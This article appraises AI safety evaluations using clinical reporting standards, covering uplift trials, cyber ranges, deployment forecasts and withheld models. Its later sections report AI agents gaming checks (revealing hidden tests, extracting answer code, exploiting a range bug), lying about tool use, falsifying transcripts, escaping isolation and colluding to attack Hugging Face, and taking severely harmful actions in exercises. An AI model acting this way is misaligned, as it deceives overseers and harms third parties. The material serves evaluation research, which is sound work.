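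| Losses | 13 with AI and 12 without fell short on attendance | Not stated |
| Analysis by assigned group | Yes, with dropouts counted as failures | Not stated |
| Effect and interval | Both given | Averages for the AI groups, but no control average in the text and no interval |
| AI version | Model families named, with two models added during the trial | An earlier version than the released model, without its usual safeguards |
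| User skill | Four hours of AI training for both groups | Training not stated |
| Errors | Examples from transcripts, such as wrong DNA sequences | Critical failures counted, without separating the model's mistakes from the user's |

The gaps on allocation are the most serious. If Anthropic recruited a new group for each model, the comparison between models isn't randomised, and differences in the biologists' skill could be mistaken for differences between the models. The schedule also changed between trials. Participants with Opus 4.5 had four days to fit in their 16 hours of work, while those with the two newer models had three. Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the differences.

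Leaving out the spread of scores also makes it hard to judge whether chance could explain a difference between groups. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If the standard deviation in each group was 2, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 4.1 failures, and Mythos Preview was probably more helpful. If it was 3, the interval runs from −0.4 to 5.0, and chance could explain the difference.

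The missing details weaken the claim about how much Mythos Preview helped, but not Anthropic's conclusion that these biologists failed to produce a sound protocol in the time they had. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The best protocol written with the model had two, so every participant who used it did worse than that threshold, whatever the control group scored.

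Anthropic also uses the term "uplift trial" for studies in which it describes no control group. In one, ten biologists all used Mythos Preview to write a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped. The experts could not see what the same people would have written without it. In the June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, five teams rated their own uplift in a similar exercise. Anthropic mentions an internet-only group in its chemical tests and calls the uplift over that group "significant", but gives no numbers for either group.

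### Ten people in each group

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 20% of novices can do a task without AI and 50% can do it with AI, which would be a worrying amount of help. Researchers run a trial with 10 people in each group and compare the groups' success rates using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, at the usual two-sided 5% level.

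On average, two people will succeed without AI and five with it. That result has a p-value of 0.35, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +60 percentage points. For a significant result, the AI group would need at least five more successes than the other group, such as five against none, and sometimes six. The chance of such a result, which is the trial's power, is 13%. A one-sided test would raise the power to only about 25%. The researchers would need about 45 people in each group for 80% power.

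A finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial of this size is therefore weak evidence of safety. The trial has an 87% chance of producing that finding if the model gives this much help and an over 99% chance if it gives none, so the finding should lower the odds that the model is this helpful by only about an eighth. The rare significant result would overstate the help, showing a difference of at least 50 percentage points when the true difference is 30.

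*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 randomised trial with 15 red teams that found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that the Los Alamos pilot was too small to give significant results, and stresses what researchers can learn by watching people use the model.

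Even a large trial can be underpowered if the task turns out to be too hard. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power. Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate to about 12%. The researchers say the trial was underpowered. Its result is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

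A non-inferiority trial is a better design for showing that a difference is small. Clinical researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be, and accept it only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. Under CONSORT, authors should state whether they used this design. A developer could adapt it by fixing the largest acceptable uplift, say 10 percentage points, and claiming safety only if the upper limit of the interval was lower. If 20% of people succeed without AI and the model gives no help, the developer would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, far more than any of the laboratory trials had.

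### Unskilled users and controls who use AI

An uplift trial measures how much help its participants can get from a model, which may be much less than the model can provide. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups, so the training did not differ between groups. But it may not have been enough. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

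People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that practice wouldn't help, because the researchers didn't assign people to use AI more or less, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. In the desk study, novices with AI did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that the users were limiting performance.

Anthropic tried to remove this limit in an exercise with Mythos 5 by pairing each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models. The task was to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, and Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all six pairs were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in five. The pairing is a good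 idea, but it needs a control group. No pair worked without AI, so Anthropic relied on graders' estimates that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days, compared with 16 hours.

Participants in the control group can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. If 30% of the internet group in the worked example secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the internet group's success rate would rise from 20% to 29%. The measured uplift would fall from 30 percentage points to 21, and the researchers would need roughly twice as many participants to detect it. Analysing participants by assigned group keeps this dilution in the result. Underestimating the effect is usually a cautious error in a drug trial, but in an uplift trial it makes the model look safer than it is.

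Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on the participants' devices and the network. Four of the 76 controls still reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. CONSORT 2025 covers such outside help under "concomitant care", the other treatment that patients receive during a trial. Anthropic writes that it measures uplift against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, but it doesn't explain how it kept newer AI away from its internet-only group. Unless AI tools are blocked, a person searching the web in 2026 is likely to read AI-written answers.

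### How long a result lasts

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The result can't be attributed to any one model because participants chose from a set that changed during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis on which participants got bad advice.

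*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a GovAI essay by a co-author of the trial, argues that long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It proposes separate trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do, and recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It says a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost. Each repeat would need its own control group, because the internet and people's familiarity with AI change along with the models.

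## Long agent tasks: lost runs and changed versions

In an agent task, evaluators give a model a goal and software tools, such as a command line, and let it work alone. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next step, and may continue for hours or days. For computer security, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks built by experts, with weaknesses that a model has to exploit in sequence.

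Because each run takes so long, evaluators often do only 10 or 12 per model. How they count one crashed run can then move the result by 8 to 10 percentage points. If we treat each run as a participant, crashed runs fall under the flow and timing domain of QUADAS. Neither STARD nor QUADAS mentions agent runs, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

### Runs that crash or stop early

For an agent task, a flow diagram like STARD's would show how many runs started, crashed, reached a time or spending limit, were excluded, were rescored after someone read the logs, and were counted in the headline result.

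Crashes can bias a result because longer runs are more likely to crash. Suppose a model succeeds half the time. Its successful runs take 15 hours, its failing runs continue to a 60-hour limit, and the test system has a 1% chance of crashing in any hour. About 86% of the successful runs would finish, but only 55% of the failing ones. The success rate would be 61% among completed runs, or 43% if the evaluators counted every crash as a failure. Neither figure matches the true rate of 50%, but a reader who has all the counts can calculate both.

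The reason for a crash also matters, because the model might be partly responsible, for example if it started a program that used up its machine's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that how the computers are set up can change coding scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models.

Runs that reach a token limit are a different problem, since the model might have succeeded if it had continued. In its tests on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI averaged 15 runs for some older models up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs beyond that point, and marked the change on its graph. If evaluators continued only the most promising runs, the average would rise even if the extra tokens made no difference. AISI has since found that raising compute limits changes both a model's measured ability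 and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

Evaluators can also bias a result by deciding when to stop testing. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs and they stop at the first success or after ten runs, whichever comes first, they will report an average success rate of 24%. Stopping once an estimate is precise enough, as AISI does with a tool called optstop, is much safer, but the report should still state the stopping rule. STARD's item on the intended sample size serves a similar purpose.

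### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described AISI's hardest range so far. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

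The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. The models started with network access but no passwords, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To succeed, they had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research part of the network.

AISI began 12 runs with each of the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. All 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. An infrastructure problem cut short one run with GPT-6 Astra, and the other 11 succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the problem was unrelated to the test. "Every completed run" therefore means 23 of the 24 that began.

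Counting the lost run as a failure makes little difference. It lowers GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 100% to 92% and the lower limit of the 95% interval from 72% to 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, but that is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. After 12 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 3 it could be as high as 71%. A complete flow diagram would include the number of attempts, any practice runs, and how far the lost run had got.

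All these runs also took place on one network. They give a fairly good estimate of how often the models can break into Zero Energy, but for a claim about company networks in general, the sample size is one.

The setup error is more serious than the lost run. A fault in the range's router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Bias and applicability need separate judgements here. The table gives a descriptive appraisal, not a QUADAS rating.

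| Feature of the test | Could it distort the success rate on this range? | Does it limit what the result means for a real company? |
|---|---|---|
| One lost run | Hardly, even if it counts as a failure | No |
| Setup error | Yes, if the question is whether the models can break in from outside. No, if it is what they can do from an inside position. | Yes. It applies to attackers who already have a foothold. |
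| Safeguards off | No, because the test concerns ability | Yes, for attackers who use the public version and can't get around its safeguards |
| Automated protection, but no security team | No | Yes. The models never had to avoid people who were looking for them. |
| One Windows protection off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | No | Somewhat. An up-to-date network could be harder to attack. |
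| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | No | Yes, in either direction |
| Limited budget and tools, with no human help | It could make the rate too low as a measure of the most the models can do | Yes. A skilled attacker might get more out of them. |

The risk of bias is low for the claim that these models can take over this network when they start inside it. AISI set out to test a broader claim, and it plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

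Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the security centre warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. The two statements are consistent, because many real networks may be less secure than the range.

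### When a model cheats

A model can also complete a task in a way the evaluators did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. How evaluators score cheating can determine the result, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

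METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). When METR discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR published all three results and considered none of them robust.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 2 hours and ten at tasks that take 16 hours, and it cheats in six of its attempts at the longer tasks.

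| | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating is failure | If excluded | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hour tasks | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16-hour tasks | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| All tasks | 9 | 5 | 6 | 45% | 64% | 75% |
| 50% time horizon | | | | 4.5 hours | 6.4 hours | 420 hours |

The last row assumes that the log-odds of success, written L, fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. There are three doublings between 2 and 16 hours, so

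time horizon = 2 hours × 2^(3 × L₂ ÷ (L₂ − L₁₆))

If cheating counts as success, the model does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so L₂ − L₁₆ is close to zero. The formula then gives a horizon far longer than any task in the test.

Excluding the cheating runs changes the mix of tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise. Of the 14 remaining runs, ten are on short tasks and four are on long ones. Giving the two lengths equal weight would lower the overall success rate from 64% to about 53%. Even this lower figure assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in the excluded runs as in the other long ones.

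Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. With so few long tasks, discarding the runs in which the model cheated left several of the most informative ones with no data.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do honest software work. It is less cautious if the question is whether the model is dangerous, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task properly. Finding a hidden answer in the test software can also take hacking skill. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

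The standard rule also depends on catching cheating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR uses automated monitors to do this. Any cheating run they miss counts as a success. The problem extends beyond Sol. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of an earlier METR report, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

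METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Evaluators could therefore state more clearly what the task allows, close the loophole and repeat the affected runs, much as a laboratory asks for a second sample when the first is contaminated. If they can't, they should give the result under all three rules.

The router fault in Zero Energy is a borderline case of cheating. Models that used it exploited a bug in the test environment, which fits METR's definition. If every successful run used the fault and AISI had applied METR's rule, all 23 successes would have counted as failures. AISI instead kept the successes and narrowed its claim to attacks from inside the network. This was more informative, because the later steps still required the models to defeat real defences, and routers in real companies have faults too.

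### Which version the testers had

A model's name doesn't always identify which version evaluators tested. AISI ran two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. Someone who read only the first result would have underestimated the model.

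Evaluators should measure a model's ability on the final checkpoint without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do, but they should test the safeguards on the exact configuration that the public will get. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. Those safeguards matter for the risk from ordinary users, but they don't weaken the finding about the model's ability. To apply that finding to the released model, a reader would need to know whether OpenAI trained the model further after the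 test.

Changing safeguards after a test causes more difficulty when the evaluators were testing the safeguards themselves. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified severe cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI was unable to check that configuration properly. AISI's result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the evidence for the new ones came from OpenAI. A similar mismatch arises in the dipstick study when a patient takes antibiotics between the two tests.

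The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicators recorded, for each developer, whether the final safety tests used the version that the company released.

Evaluators can also test again after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released system. The team found two new flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, and it might have reported them as harmless if it had stopped there. After more work, it combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

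### How long the testers had

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10 to 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take nearly eight days back to back, so AISI must have run several at once. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Only two runs of that length would fit back to back in four days, and a 24-hour limit would have made a model that usually succeeds look as if it usually fails.

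More computers can't shorten a single run, and they help even less when testing safeguards depends on skilled people. Suppose experts need an average of 24 hours of work to find a new jailbreak after a developer fixes one, with the same chance of success in every hour. They would miss it 78% of the time in a six-hour retest and 5% of the time in a 72-hour retest. A report that testers found no jailbreak is therefore weak evidence unless it also states how many hours they spent on the final configuration.

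## Evidence from models in use

Doctors can check a test result against what later happens to the patient. Developers can similarly check a model's test results against its behavior in use, which sometimes contradicts them. On one set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content 3.9% of the time, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1, but in ordinary ChatGPT conversations the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

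The figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Forecasting behaviour in use requires ordinary conversations. The difficult prompts are ones that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card that error rates on them are not representative of average traffic.

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, the clinical standards for prediction models, and DECIDE-AI, the standard for early live studies, can be used to judge such forecasts and the follow-up after release. The developers and investigators discussed here did not use them, so applying them to this work is also an extrapolation.

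### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI judge checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content or harmful emotional influence. The team adapted the other nine, mostly forms of dishonesty, from a December 2025 OpenAI post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the new model's rate after release, which the same judge then measures in real conversations.

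For GPT-5.4, the team took the replayed conversations from a sample of about 200,000 that users had with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and January 2026. They compared the forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The table shows eight of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
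| Stating facts it has privately marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median replay-based forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The method caught a threefold rise in lying about tools but failed badly on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled.

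Replaying conversations also largely avoids models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

### How good the forecast was

TRIPOD+AI has an item on how researchers measured a model's performance, including calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed ones. Calibration also applies to this method, although it estimates a rate across many conversations rather than one patient's risk, as clinical prediction models do. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This shows that forecasts were generally higher for more common misbehaviour, but not that they were calibrated, because halving every forecast would not change the correlation.

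The individual rates are more informative. For the 11 kinds of content and emotional influence, the GPT-5.4 forecasts total 222 per 100,000, and the observed rates total 312. Eight of the 11 forecasts were too low. A clinical researcher might recalibrate by multiplying the next set of forecasts by 1.4, then check whether this helped on the next release.

Williams and colleagues also compared their replay forecast with a simpler one, which assumed that each rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. The replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and their planned statistical test found no advantage (p = 0.66). OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay was closer in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and a forecast of no change is necessarily wrong by at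 least a factor of 1.5 in each of them.

The comparison with the difficult prompts has a similar weakness. Among the larger changes over three releases, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six errors were on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe reply, so the result was a tie. Excluding those three cases reduces the replay's lead from five cases to two, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10.

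**Validation on new data.** A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would ask whether the outcomes could have influenced the forecasters. The team registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the baselines and corrected them after seeing the outcomes.

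| Version of the analysis | Replay against old rate | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the analysis in the first row tests what a developer could have known when deciding on the release. Williams and colleagues disclose all three analyses and say that the last should not count as confirmatory. Without this unusually good reporting, a reader would have seen a p-value below 0.05 and no reason to doubt it.

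They attribute the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the main difference they suspected, but they found it by studying the errors on this release, so the fix needs to be tested on another. Chance is unlikely to explain the calculator result, because a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the 95% interval around three cases reaches only to about 4.4 per 100,000.

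Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When the team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough independent check on common failures.

**Missing outcomes.** Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should explain how they handled missing data and why they left any out. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and all traffic from employees, enterprise customers, developers' applications and the coding product Codex. They applied the same exclusions to the forecast and the follow-up, so the comparison is fair for the conversations that remained. It can't show how GPT-5.4 behaved in the excluded traffic, including temporary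 chats, which a person planning something harmful may well prefer.

The judge can also miss outcomes. Because the same judge produced the forecast and the observed rate, both would leave out any kind of misbehaviour it always misses, and the forecast would look perfectly calibrated. False alarms are a problem when they differ between models. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that OpenAI suspected such a difference when tests on production-like traffic showed GPT-5.5 giving overconfident answers and pretending to be human more often. The commentary argues for assuming the worst until someone has checked, which seems right for a safety decision.

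### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

In the follow-up of GPT-5.4, the team also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out any new kind that occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. If a model gave a billion replies a day, a failure just under that limit would happen more than 28,000 times daily.

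Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate risks that a test is too small to show. Instead of recording whether a query produced a harmful reply, they measured its elicitation probability, p, the chance that it would do so on any one attempt. A query that fails a hundred times in a row may still have a p of one in a million. If n people each send one query, then

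chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a p of one in 100,000, that chance is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The highest probabilities usually matter most. Jones and colleagues found that −log p for the most dangerous of n queries falls roughly as a power of n, so they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then work about once in 60 attempts.

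They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence, and this method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

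By the standards of PROBAST+AI, this is validation on new data only in a narrow sense. Jones and colleagues use "deployment" to mean a larger batch of queries that a model generated from the same instructions. They did not study what happens when real users ask different things or when attackers adapt. For most of the experiments, the outcome was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same harmful instructions. The method could help a developer decide where to look more closely, but its output does not measure the rate of harm in use.

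### Models that fail are withheld

Follow-up after release has a more basic gap, because developers release only the models that pass. They therefore follow up every "negative" (a model that passed) and none of the "positives" (those that failed). This is partial verification, as in the dipstick study, but in reverse.

Suppose evaluators test 100 models and 80 pass. Of those 80, four turn out to be seriously harmful in use. The numbers are invented.

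| | Harmful in use | Not harmful in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the evaluation, withheld | Unknown | Unknown | 20 |
| Passes the evaluation, released | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The predictive value of a pass is 76 of 80, or 95%. Sensitivity, the share of harmful models that failed the evaluation, cannot be calculated because the top row, for the withheld models, is empty. If all 20 withheld models would have been harmful, sensitivity is 20 of 24, or 83%. If only one would have been, it is 1 of 5, or 20%. Statistical weighting cannot resolve this, because there is no sample of withheld models to weight.

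The 95% may also be less impressive than it sounds. If one of the 20 withheld models would have been harmful, then 5% of the models that failed and 5% of those that passed are harmful, and the evaluation has done no better than choosing models at random. Released models can cause little trouble for a long time even if the evaluation can't tell harmful models from harmless ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the top row. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news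 report did not name them.

Shelving the model was probably right, but it means nobody will learn from public use whether those two evaluations were correct. Data on a successor can't show this either, because a successor is a different model. Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds. Most of what anyone knows about these evaluations therefore comes from models that passed.

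Replaying conversations could fill part of the top row because it doesn't require a release. OpenAI could run a withheld model on last month's conversations and report how often it overstepped. This would be a substitute for real use, with the errors described above, but better than an empty cell. However, OpenAI already uses these simulations to inform release decisions. If an unfavorable forecast leads the company to withhold or repair a model, only the reassuring forecasts will be checked against real use.

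### Fixes made between the test and the release

When a model fails an evaluation, developers more often repair it than cancel it. This is like treating patients who test positive in a clinical study and then checking whether they became ill. Effective treatment makes the test appear to have been wrong, a distortion epidemiologists call the treatment paradox.

Suppose an evaluation correctly flags ten models as useful to attackers, and the developers' new safeguards prevent serious misuse of eight. Follow-up shows harm from only two. An observer who judged the evaluation by these outcomes would conclude that it had flagged eight of the ten models in error.

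According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the "critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and new training to resist jailbreaks. If attackers make little use of Astra, a count of attacks can't show whether the safeguards worked or the danger was smaller than the evaluation suggested.

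Developers can reduce the ambiguity by recording attempts as well as harms. If the safeguards block thousands of serious attempts, and skilled testers can complete the same tasks with the safeguards off, the evaluation's warning was justified. If hardly anyone tries, the evaluation may still have measured the model's ability correctly but overestimated how many people would try to use it.

### The intrusions of 2026 as case reports

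A medical case report describes what happened to one patient or a few. It can prove that a harm is possible and suggest what to look for, but it can't establish how often the harm occurs. The intrusions into real systems that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are evidence of this kind. All of them happened during cybersecurity evaluations, either before a decision on public release or unconnected to one.

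In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 that should have been isolated from one another began communicating, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out over six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

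The agents recruited one another, so this is closer to one outbreak than to 700 separate cases, and dividing 700 by the number of agents would not measure a propensity to attack. The records also had gaps. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, although it describes those readers as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

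A clinical reader would also check who set the investigation's terms. OpenAI chose the dates and questions in scope and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's account gives a start date of 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators when it drafted the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

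Anthropic investigated four incidents of its own, covering seven runs. In each, an evaluation partner had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The assessment found that the models repeatedly explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task despite the possibility of harm. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

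#### What earlier evaluations had found

Earlier tests had partly detected these tendencies. Anthropic's system cards had described milder forms, such as Claude Fable 5 rationalising price-fixing in a business exercise and Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies. But the evaluations did not show how far a model might go. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In QUADAS terms, this is mostly a problem of applicability, because the tests may have been accurate for the situations they included.

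OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. An evaluation done only to approve releases would not have covered it.

Anthropic had one weak warning sign about Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worries it most. It trained two versions, only one of them on tasks designed to teach the model to stop at legitimate obstacles. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake. Users never had the other version, so data on its behaviour in use are also missing.

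After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | In a real incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | Yes, an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | Yes |
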